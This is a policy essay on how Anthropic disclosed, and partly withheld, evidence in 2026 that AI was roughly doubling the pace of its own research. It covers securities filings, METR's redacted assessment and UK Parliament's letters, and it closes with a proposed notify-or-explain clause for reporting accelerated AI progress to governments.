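Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic said that leading indicators, which appear before faster progress shows in finished models, pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speedup of 2025, but believed its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster trends. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns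 as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported to investors that research was significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast.

The private version contained the admission that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", which would have changed this message. Brinsa recounts that METR, which had derived its figure of 1.97 from the private version, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

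METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. It thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, but Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

The two sides therefore disagreed very little about the number. A speedup of 1.97 is 1.5% short of 2, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely. Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so "less than 2" was an honest best guess. The fault was in telling the public only that the company had not crossed the threshold, when readers of the private version learned that it probably had not but might have.

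A reader who knew the unravelling argument would have correctly taken "less than 2" to mean between 1.9 and 2. But a safety report shouldn't depend on readers assuming the worst about what its author leaves out. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by publishing its range, which would have given competitors almost nothing.

### Three filings in fifteen days

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and American law required it to describe the risks of its business to investors in a filing. Zinner compared three versions of that filing. The table also includes the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic dated one day before the last version of the filing.

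| Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original filing | It "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 documentation | The model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
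| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, judging by expected models and its overall pace |

On 2 November, Anthropic changed its description of missing an acceleration from something that might happen to the company, as it had put it a week earlier, to something that had happened. It didn't explain the edit, but securities law is a likely reason. A company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already come true. In October 2024 the technology company Unisys agreed to pay $4 million over such a charge. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these laws, had found that Unisys described cyber intrusions as a hypothetical risk when it knew that two had occurred.

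The admission also suggests a limit to discretion, since even a completely candid holder can only disclose an acceleration it has noticed. Dye's silent company might not know the news, and the best-informed holder in the field acknowledged that it had sometimes been in that position.

METR published its assessment three days after the first amendment, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported it the same day. When Anthropic filed the second amendment on 10 November, it deleted a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. If the July models had crossed the threshold, 118 days had passed by then, which at double speed is nearly eight months of progress at the old pace.

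The filing was an odd place for the announcement. Zinner looked for a separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom and on its safety policy page and found none. An official who checked only the policy page would have seen the August risk report as the latest entry. The filing also left out which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, and when. Anthropic had kept some evidence, including forecasts for future models, out of METR's report, so outsiders knew the finding but couldn't examine the reasons for it.

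Anthropic added that it was still assessing the data and working out the implications, and that more reports would follow. Its next visible step, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (2026), was to postpone training its next flagship model until January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, put the delay at six weeks and reported that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. Such a delay is expensive, so it is better evidence than a press release that the company takes its own finding seriously, but it doesn't reveal the pace of acceleration.

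### The redactions

Because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence behind the November assessment, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. A table like this is a modest safeguard, but it lets readers see which conclusions rest on hidden evidence.

On X, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. According to Brinsa, METR recorded the company's reasoning without endorsing it and said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

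Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but he praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all, and he accepted the redactions if the report couldn't have come out without them. The case for leniency is serious, because a company that expects to lose control of its secrets may never let an evaluator in. That case is strongest for redacting the published version, though, and Mowshowitz thought Congress should see the full report.

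### The committee's letters

British members of Parliament tested Anthropic's reasons. *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* (Koopman, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had been summoned to an urgent hearing on AI safety. On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reported that he asked for the complete report by 4 December, or a justification of each redaction.

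Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Pip White, who heads its business in the UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that the company could provide neither the full report nor the omitted information. She gave the same two reasons as before and applied them to all the redactions together. She accepted that withholding the evidence made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess. She also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

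Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but argued that this didn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by Friday 11 December, and added that the company's reasoning strengthened the concern that AI developers put competing with each other ahead of public safety.

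Byrne's second request is much harder to refuse. White gave reasons to keep the evidence from rivals, and a committee of MPs isn't a rival. In Verrecchia's terms, Byrne offered to lower the cost of disclosure, which should lead Anthropic to disclose more. If Anthropic still refuses, it will need a different reason, such as the danger of leaks.

That danger is real. In 2018 another Commons committee made a visiting American businessman hand over internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed, and its chairman published about 250 pages of them. Parliamentary privilege protects such a publication, so a company has little recourse afterwards. The number of readers matters as well. To use an invented figure, if each reader has a 1% chance of leaking a document, 15 members and staff leak it with a probability of

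1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%

compared with about 3% for three specialists.

Anthropic could reduce the risk without refusing outright. It could let members read the report in a supervised room without keeping copies. Or it could show the evidence to a few people at the UK's AI Security Institute and ask them to tell the committee whether it supports METR's conclusions. The institute is a government body that already works with Anthropic on the security of its models, and it would understand the evidence better than most MPs. Neither option would satisfy someone who thinks elected representatives should judge for themselves, but both would give the committee far more information than it has now.

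The committee has limited power to compel disclosure. It can formally order people in Britain to produce papers, but Parliament has little practical means of punishing those who refuse, and Anthropic is an American company.

Congress has a stronger tool, the subpoena. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he wants it to ask for everything the company and its chief executive know and think about acceleration. Defying a congressional subpoena is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, though the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Trade secrecy does not automatically excuse a company from complying. But a committee must be willing to issue the subpoena, so this tool also depends on someone's judgment, and a committee that has never heard of an acceleration is unlikely to ask about it.

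### Written reasons and the people who review them

Written reasons made it possible to check Anthropic's judgment in this case. Because the company had to put its estimate into a risk report, METR could calculate 1.97 from the figures and compare a private sentence with the public one. METR could have done neither if the company had only discussed the question in meetings.

A holder's report can look more convincing than it is. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and judged that its evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It also pointed out that the argument overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI could fully automate research, which is roughly what METR found at the company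 a few months later.

METR published two versions of that review because Anthropic was preparing changes to its report. It recommended the first, which dealt with the report as originally submitted. Publishing both is a good habit for any reviewer, because if only the final versions survive, readers can't tell which reasons the company had when it made the decision and which it found afterwards.

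It is much harder to say what the board did, or what the trust that helps choose the board did. The board receives the risk reports, and the trust can request outside review of them. Neither White's letter nor the passages Zinner quotes from the filings mentions either body questioning a finding. They may have done so privately, but they would still have depended on what management chose to tell them. The chief executive both approves the reports and sits on the board. Publishing a short record of the board's questions and any disagreement would let outsiders judge whether this review adds anything.

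### Evaluators inside the company

The public learned the figure for Anthropic's doubled pace from METR, so outside evaluation has produced more evidence in this case than any other check. The terms of these evaluations also improved quickly. On 1 September, METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had been able to review and edit. The evaluation relied mostly on what the company supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. METR had ten working days to test the model itself. Anthropic could still veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but its stated right over the November assessment was to remove non-public information.

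Anthropic next announced a standing arrangement, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), that would give six METR staff employee-like access. It gave up any veto over their reports but kept a right to require narrow redactions. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, and notes that a White House accord on superintelligence advocates similar steps across the industry.

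Anthropic compared the embedded staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Like those examiners, evaluators who are present all year can notice a change before anyone writes a report about it. They could also see whether employees had raised a concern that the report left out. But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't delete anything from what they tell the regulator, whereas METR's staff have no regulator to report to. The British committee asked Anthropic, not METR, for the full report, and Anthropic could refuse.

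The right to redact would do much less harm if it applied only to publication. An evaluator could then send the complete findings to a named government office and publish a redacted version. Narrower redactions alone may not be enough, because someone still has to decide what counts as narrow. Anthropic presumably thought the November redactions were no wider than necessary.

METR took no payment for the November assessment, which protects it from financial pressure. But it still depends on Anthropic for access, and a company that dislikes how an evaluator voices disagreement can invite a different evaluator next time. A law requiring access would remove most of that worry.

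### Staff who disagree

Employees know more than any visitor, and a company can't redact what they already know. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 let them report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and take complaints about the officer to the board. But the officer gives final approval to the risk reports and publicly defended the redactions, so an employee who thought the August wording was misleading would have had good reason to go straight to the board.

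California's Senate Bill 53 protects certain safety staff only when they report a substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the act. Someone who believes that the pace is 2.1 when the company says 1.9 has found neither, and may not even have found an error, because reasonable estimates can differ widely.

Securities law offers a more promising route. Anyone can tell the SEC that a company has misled investors, and if the information leads to penalties above $1 million, the SEC pays the informant between 10% and 30% of what it collects. This covers false or misleading statements about acceleration that matter to investors, but it doesn't apply if the company has said nothing.

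Nobody is known to have used any of these routes over the acceleration data. Staff had more effect through METR's interviews, where they disagreed about what was causing the speedup. METR's note that most researchers leaned against a July crossing was also useful because it implied that some leaned the other way. A holder could easily include in its own reports a count of how many leaned each way.

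### What securities law achieved

The clearest admissions came from the filings. Within fifteen days, Anthropic went from warning that it might miss an acceleration to stating that it had met its threshold. No other check led the company itself to report such a finding. In response to the committee's letter, Anthropic broadly agreed with METR, but it did so more than three weeks later and disclosed no new evidence.

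A company selling shares to the public for the first time must file a full description of its business, and investors can sue if the description leaves out a material fact that the law requires. The pressure to disclose eases after the company is listed. It must still publish quarterly and annual reports and announce certain events, but American law doesn't generally require it to disclose everything important as soon as it knows it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't use the main anti-fraud rule to sue over pure silence, though they can sue over half-truths, meaning statements that mislead because of what they leave out.

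Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, nine days after the finding, so its next findings will come under the looser rules. The distinction between silence and half-truth also gives companies a reason to disclose less. A listed company that reported "less than a factor of 2" without the doubts might face a legal claim, while saying nothing about the pace would be safer. Lawyers may well advise future companies to put less in their risk reports.

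Investors also need different information than governments do. They want to know whether faster research will make the company more valuable or invite regulation, and a filing can cover that without helping a government judge how much time it has left to prepare. The duty to disclose falls only on companies that raise money from the public, so a privately held developer could meet the same threshold without having to report it.

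### A deadline that starts with a judgment

One rule in securities law gives a company room for judgment and then holds it to a strict deadline. Listed American companies use Form 8-K to announce major events between their regular reports. In 2023 the SEC added Item 1.05 to the form, which covers cybersecurity incidents that a company determines to be *material*. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The SEC deliberately set no threshold for records stolen or dollars lost.

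The rule works in four steps:

1. After discovering an incident, the company must decide whether it is material "without unreasonable delay".
2. If it decides that the incident is material, it has four business days from that decision to file.
3. The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company. It can leave out technical details that would hinder the response.
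4. If the company doesn't yet have some of this information, it must say so in the filing and add the information within four business days of determining it.

Suppose a company discovers a break-in on Monday 2 March and decides on Thursday 12 March that it is material. It must file by Wednesday 18 March. The four business days for filing are fixed, but whether the company may take ten days to decide depends on what counts as reasonable. The SEC's examples of unreasonable delay include postponing a board committee's meeting past the time it normally takes to convene, and changing internal procedures to extend the deadline for assessing an ongoing incident. The second example is close to rewriting a threshold as a model approaches it.

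Acceleration isn't a cybersecurity incident, so Item 1.05 didn't apply to Anthropic. A similar rule would have made little difference in November, when the company announced its finding only eight days after writing that it might be imminent. Any long delay came earlier. In August Anthropic considered the question promptly and concluded that the speedup was below a factor of two. Under a rule like Item 1.05, a company that decides an event isn't material files nothing, so no outsider learns that it made the decision. For acceleration data, these are the decisions that most need to be reviewed by someone else.

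In the first months of Item 1.05, several companies filed under it before they had decided whether an incident was material, or after deciding that it wasn't. In May 2024 the head of the SEC's corporation finance division encouraged companies to report such cases under a different item, so that investors wouldn't mistake them for serious ones. Faced with a short deadline and possible penalties, some companies preferred to disclose too soon, so a rule can evidently change the balance of risks between disclosing and staying silent even when the company keeps the decision.

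Under Item 1.05, a company also can't postpone a filing because it believes secrecy would be safer. Only the US Attorney General can allow a delay, by finding that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by another 30 and, in extraordinary circumstances involving national security, by 60 more. Anthropic's claim that its evidence could speed up other developers is partly an argument about public safety. Under such a rule, a government official would decide whether that argument justified a delay, and for how long.

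## Combining a trigger with judgment: a worked design

Under Item 1.05, a company that decides an incident isn't material can keep that decision to itself. A combined rule can close this gap by requiring the holder, when a measured signal triggers the rule, to make a written decision that someone else can examine. Each part of the rule addresses a different failure and has its own drawback.

### Immediate triggers before graded judgment

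A proposal for AI incidents already has this structure. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, set out eight criteria to apply in sequence, which amount to these questions:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Is the incident out of scope, for instance because the use was military?
3. Does it involve help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, stolen model weights, or a developer losing control of its model? If so, escalate immediately.
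4. Is it a single event or part of a pattern?
5. How severe is the harm, on a five-level scale?
6. If the harm isn't severe enough by itself, must countries work together to stop it spreading?
7. Is any of the harm irreversible, with consequences in other countries?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a risk that others haven't dealt with?

The trigger in question 3 applies before anyone has confirmed harm. A developer that discovers its weights have been stolen will probably never see what the thief does with them, so waiting for proof of harm would use up the time available to respond. The later questions call for judgment, and a near miss leads only to an alert.

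Gomez and Machado also compared their criteria with the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53, and found three kinds of rule that tend to miss incidents. Some apply only after harm is confirmed, some cover single incidents when the harm builds up over many, and some use legal terms that nobody can test under time pressure. Rules on acceleration can fail in the same ways. Waiting for an observed doubling is like waiting for confirmed harm. Anthropic's promise of outside review applies to one model at a time, although acceleration is a trend across models. And nobody can settle in two weeks whether a speedup is "substantially attributable" to automation. For such terms, Gomez and Machado recommend choosing measurable substitutes in advance and testing the definitions on paper against realistic cases to see which fail.

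Their immediate triggers don't carry over directly to acceleration, because a pace of 1.5 times the baseline, unlike stolen weights, isn't an emergency. An early trigger should therefore lead to something much milder, such as a confidential letter.

### Two tiers and a written decision

The design starts with two thresholds. A pace 1.5 times the baseline triggers confidential notice to one government office, and a pace twice the baseline triggers public notice. The lower threshold compensates for slow and imprecise measures. If an index is as precise as the one in METR's main analysis, it will read 1.5 or more about 96% of the time when the pace has doubled, but 2 or more only half the time. If the pace hasn't changed, it will read 1.5 or more only about 0.5% of the time. These figures ignore errors in the choice of models or method, so the real error rates would be higher.

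The low tier should count all acceleration, whatever its cause, so that no one has to estimate what the pace would have been without AI before notifying the government. The drawback is that some notices will concern speedups that AI had nothing to do with. OpenAI might have had to send such a notice in 2024, after it introduced its reasoning models.

Such cases are the reason for a notify-or-explain rule at 1.5, with an outside reviewer to judge the holder's reasons. The rule leaves a record when a holder looks at its data and decides that they don't matter. OpenAI could have given its reasons in a page.

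A weakness of this design is that a holder determined not to disclose can always offer some reason. The reviewer must therefore accept or reject the reasons by a deadline, and if the reviewer misses it, the reasons should count as rejected. Accepted reasons should also expire, because an explanation such as Anthropic's for Mythos Preview can become wrong within months. These steps add paperwork and can delay a justified notice by several weeks.

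### Who decides, and who may warn early

The third choice is to have someone other than the holder decide whether the pace has doubled. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, shows why the reviewer's exact task matters. The company reported that its internal measures found no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" and that external testing was consistent with this. METR (2026) had tested the model on five tasks over ten working days, asking whether it would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, but wrote that it had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold in the company's policies. A reader of the card could easily think that an outsider had confirmed the finding, although no outsider had been asked to assess whether the pace had doubled.

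The rule should also make the review automatic, because a power to call in a reviewer may go unused. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but it had not asked for one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Outside review takes time, and the reviewer may be wrong. Bodkin and colleagues' audits of researchers' understanding include a right of appeal, which would suit disclosure too. An appeal should delay only the public announcement. The confidential notice should still go to officials, because they can quietly drop it if it proves mistaken.

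A fixed measure may also miss the development that matters most. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. The researchers doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it was meant to mark.

The remedy is a right to warn the office even when the threshold hasn't been reached. A developer might use it when it forecasts that its next model will remove a bottleneck, and an evaluator might use it when interviews suggest that the index is missing something. The right resembles the alert for near misses in the incident proposal. Evaluators and employees can use it only if it overrides their confidentiality agreements, at least for letters to the office. But a developer that can't be sure what visitors will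 report may admit fewer of them or show them less. Developers might also warn too readily to impress investors, though a confidential letter is unlikely to reach them.

### What the notice contains and how the rule changes

A notice should give the finding and its uncertainty without describing how the company got there. A useful model is the November assessment, in which METR stated its main conclusions and flagged what Anthropic had removed. A notice in that style, in invented wording but with METR's published figures, would fit in a paragraph:

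> Since October 2025 our models have improved 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate is 1.4 when we include other developers' models. We think AI causes about 80% of the speedup, but this is very uncertain. We have withheld most of the evidence we consider most informative.

Anthropic let METR publish all of these figures, so it could hardly object that disclosing them in a confidential letter would reveal its methods. A minimum notice therefore deals with most of the case for secrecy. But the office can't check the figures itself, so it has to rely on the reviewer, who can see the evidence behind them.

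The last part of the design is a delay before any change to the rule takes effect. The company would report under both versions in the meantime, and an outside reviewer would publish comments. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons shows what reporting under both versions would add. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons. The Next Web reports that it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that its models might give such people significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. Had it been reporting under both versions, it would also have had to say whether the models met the old one.

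The drawback is that a threshold everyone knows is bad stays in force a little longer. But the reviewer can only comment, not veto, so a cautious reviewer cannot block improvements indefinitely.

### A model clause

The clause below is an illustration. Its numbers are starting points for argument, and "the Office" and "the Reviewer" stand for bodies that a law or agreement would have to name.

> *Illustration: notice of accelerated AI progress*
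>
> (1) Each month, the developer calculates its pace of progress by the published method, counting every model its staff use.
>
> (2) If the result is at least 1.5 times the baseline, the developer has 14 days to send the Office a notice or send the Reviewer its reasons for not giving one. If the Reviewer does not accept the reasons within 30 days, the developer must send the notice at once. Accepted reasons expire 90 days after filing. After the first notice, another is due only when the result has moved by 0.25.
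>
> (3) A notice gives the estimate, its range, the models and period covered, the likely causes, and a list of what the developer has withheld. It need not describe research methods. The Office replies within 30 days.
>
> (4) Within 45 days of each notice, the Reviewer decides whether the pace is more likely than not to be double the baseline, now or within six months. If so, or if the developer has withheld evidence needed to decide, the Office publishes the finding after 14 days, subject to appeal.
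>
> (5) The developer, the Reviewer and their staff may warn the Office at any time, despite any confidentiality agreement.
>
> (6) A change to the method, baseline or thresholds takes effect 90 days after the developer publishes it with the Reviewer's comments. Until then, both versions apply.

### Three designs on the 2026 record

The figures from 2026 are enough for a rough test of the clause against the two simpler designs. The August risk report came out on 14 August, the date of Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Paragraph 1 counts unreleased models because Model 2, an internal model, appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, gave no figure for acceleration. The later figure comes from the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, which can be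 dated from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) if the company published the two together.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview documentation | 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the trend breaks |
| 14 August | Risk report on the models of 15 July | Public version: less than 2. Private version: just below 2, plausibly more |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 system card | "in line with current trends" |
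| 22 September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| 7 October | Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |

The figures for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are the ones Mowshowitz gives. Some numbers in the table cover the whole change in pace, while others may cover only AI's part in it, and their baselines differ.

**A trigger on an observed doubling** would have produced no notice by 5 December if it required a best estimate of at least 2. METR's main estimate was 1.9, and Anthropic's own finding wouldn't have counted as an observation because it was based on expected models and the company's overall pace. A looser test, met if any part of the range reached 2, would have required notice to the government as early as April, so the outcome depends entirely on the choice of statistical test.

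**Pure discretion** is harder to test because Anthropic didn't have it. The company had promised regular risk reports, had given METR access and was subject to securities law. Disclosure was therefore probably better than it would have been under pure discretion. The public got a first indication on 14 August, a warning on 2 November and the finding itself on 10 November. SiliconANGLE reported that in August the company was already less confident than before that it was below the threshold.

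**The model clause** gives different dates depending on which figure starts the clock:

| Figure that starts the clock | Assumption | Confidential notice due |
|---|---|---|
| April's range | The reviewer rejects the explanation that people caused the jump | 13 June at the latest |
| The private estimate of just below 2 | Anthropic had it by 15 July | 29 July |
| The same estimate | Anthropic had it only when the report came out | 28 August |
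| At least 1.5, for Opus 5.5 | Only figures in the system cards from September onwards count | 6 October |
| METR's 1.9 | Only an outside estimate counts | 19 November |

The most realistic dates are 29 July and 28 August. The private estimate came from Anthropic's leading indicators, so these dates hold only if the published method would have given a similar result. If the reviewer had accepted Anthropic's explanation in spring, that explanation would have expired by 12 August. Anthropic could hardly have filed it again, because by then the company believed its models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

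A notice on 28 August would have reached the government 74 days before Anthropic announced its finding. At double pace, that is about five months of progress at the old rate. The clause would have had less advantage over the public risk report of 14 August, since the notice would have come at most 16 days before it and might have come two weeks after. In August, the clause would have added the range, telling officials that the estimate was just below 2 and might be higher, which the public report left out.

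The public tier might not have been faster. With a first notice on 28 August, the reviewer would have had until 12 October to decide, and the Office would have published any positive finding on 26 October, about two weeks before Anthropic published its own. But METR took 85 days from starting work to publish its assessment, and a reviewer that took as long would have reported on 21 November, after Anthropic. To meet the 45-day deadline, the reviewer would have needed to know the data already. The reviewer also might not have found a crossing. Most of the relevant researchers leaned against one in July, though the clause's six-month outlook would have made a positive finding easier.

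This test also makes the clause look better than it is, because anyone who chooses 1.5 after seeing estimates of 1.7 to 1.97 knows that it will work. The result also depends on which published method is used. If the method had included other developers' models, METR's figure of 1.4 would have been too low for the first tier, and there might have been no notice. So the method matters more than the number in the clause, and the parties would have to agree on the method before they knew the result.

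### Objections to the design

A low tier could produce many routine letters. If six developers above 1.5 each wrote every month, the Office would get 72 letters a year, and its staff would soon stop reading them. Paragraph 2 therefore requires another notice only when the estimate moves by 0.25. A developer whose pace rose steadily from 1.5 to 3 would send seven notices, so six developers would send 42, however long it took.

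Some evidence suggests that people read such reports when they contain something new. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says he was sceptical of the company's periodic reports at first but changed his mind. He found almost all of the 186-page August report new in substance. A one-page notice would take an official much less effort to read. But banking supervisors had most of the banks that later failed on their watch lists and often did nothing, so getting officials' attention isn't enough. Requiring the Office to reply makes somebody responsible for an answer, though it can't ensure a good one. The Office would also need staff who understand the figures, which is part of IFP's case for giving CAISI more money.

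The objection about access is more serious, because an outside judge can see only what the holder shows. Even METR, which got better access than it had expected between August and October 2026, worked from records and interviews and didn't try the unreleased models. Under paragraph 4, missing evidence therefore counts against the developer. If the reviewer can't decide because the company has held something back, the Office publishes the finding anyway. This gives the company a reason to show the evidence as long as the clause binds it, since it could leave a voluntary policy.

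Access has been improving even without such a law. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor measures such as how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The clause would require at least one more measure, the rate of progress. Bodkin and colleagues also mention a proposal for governments to license private organisations to verify compliance. A licence would give the reviewer a legal position that didn't depend on the company inviting it back.

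Even with full access, a reviewer may not reach a judgment worth trusting. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, so she wants the evidence to be public so that people don't have to rely on opaque judgment. Her main subject is the risk of losing control of AI, which is harder to measure than the pace of progress. But the methods for measuring pace aren't settled either, as estimates for Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9. The clause partly meets her concern by making the method public. It would be better if the reviewer also published how its staff had split, since METR's team wasn't unanimous.

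Finally, if a rule binds only one company, the government learns about only that company, and officials may wrongly take silence from the others to mean that nothing is happening there. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that a law on advanced AI should cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A duty to notify with the same scope would cover the largest developers within the law's reach. It would miss a smaller company that sped up dramatically with little compute, and Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later for a similar reason.

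One of IFP's criteria for new policies is that they should not put more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage. A confidential notice meets this criterion fairly well, because it places little burden on the sender and reveals nothing to its rivals. The public tier meets it less well if it applies to only one company, which would be a reason to begin with the confidential tier alone.

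A national law can't compel developers abroad to send anything. Governments could exchange notices, but Gomez and Machado point out that triggers based on patterns across companies work only with shared definitions, compatible data formats and agreements to share the data. Acceleration data has the same problem. OpenAI's 2025 framework set its highest level at five times the 2024 pace and Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so two governments could each receive notice of "a crossing" when the speeds involved were very different. Agreeing on one index and one baseline would be worthwhile even before any two countries agreed to exchange the results.
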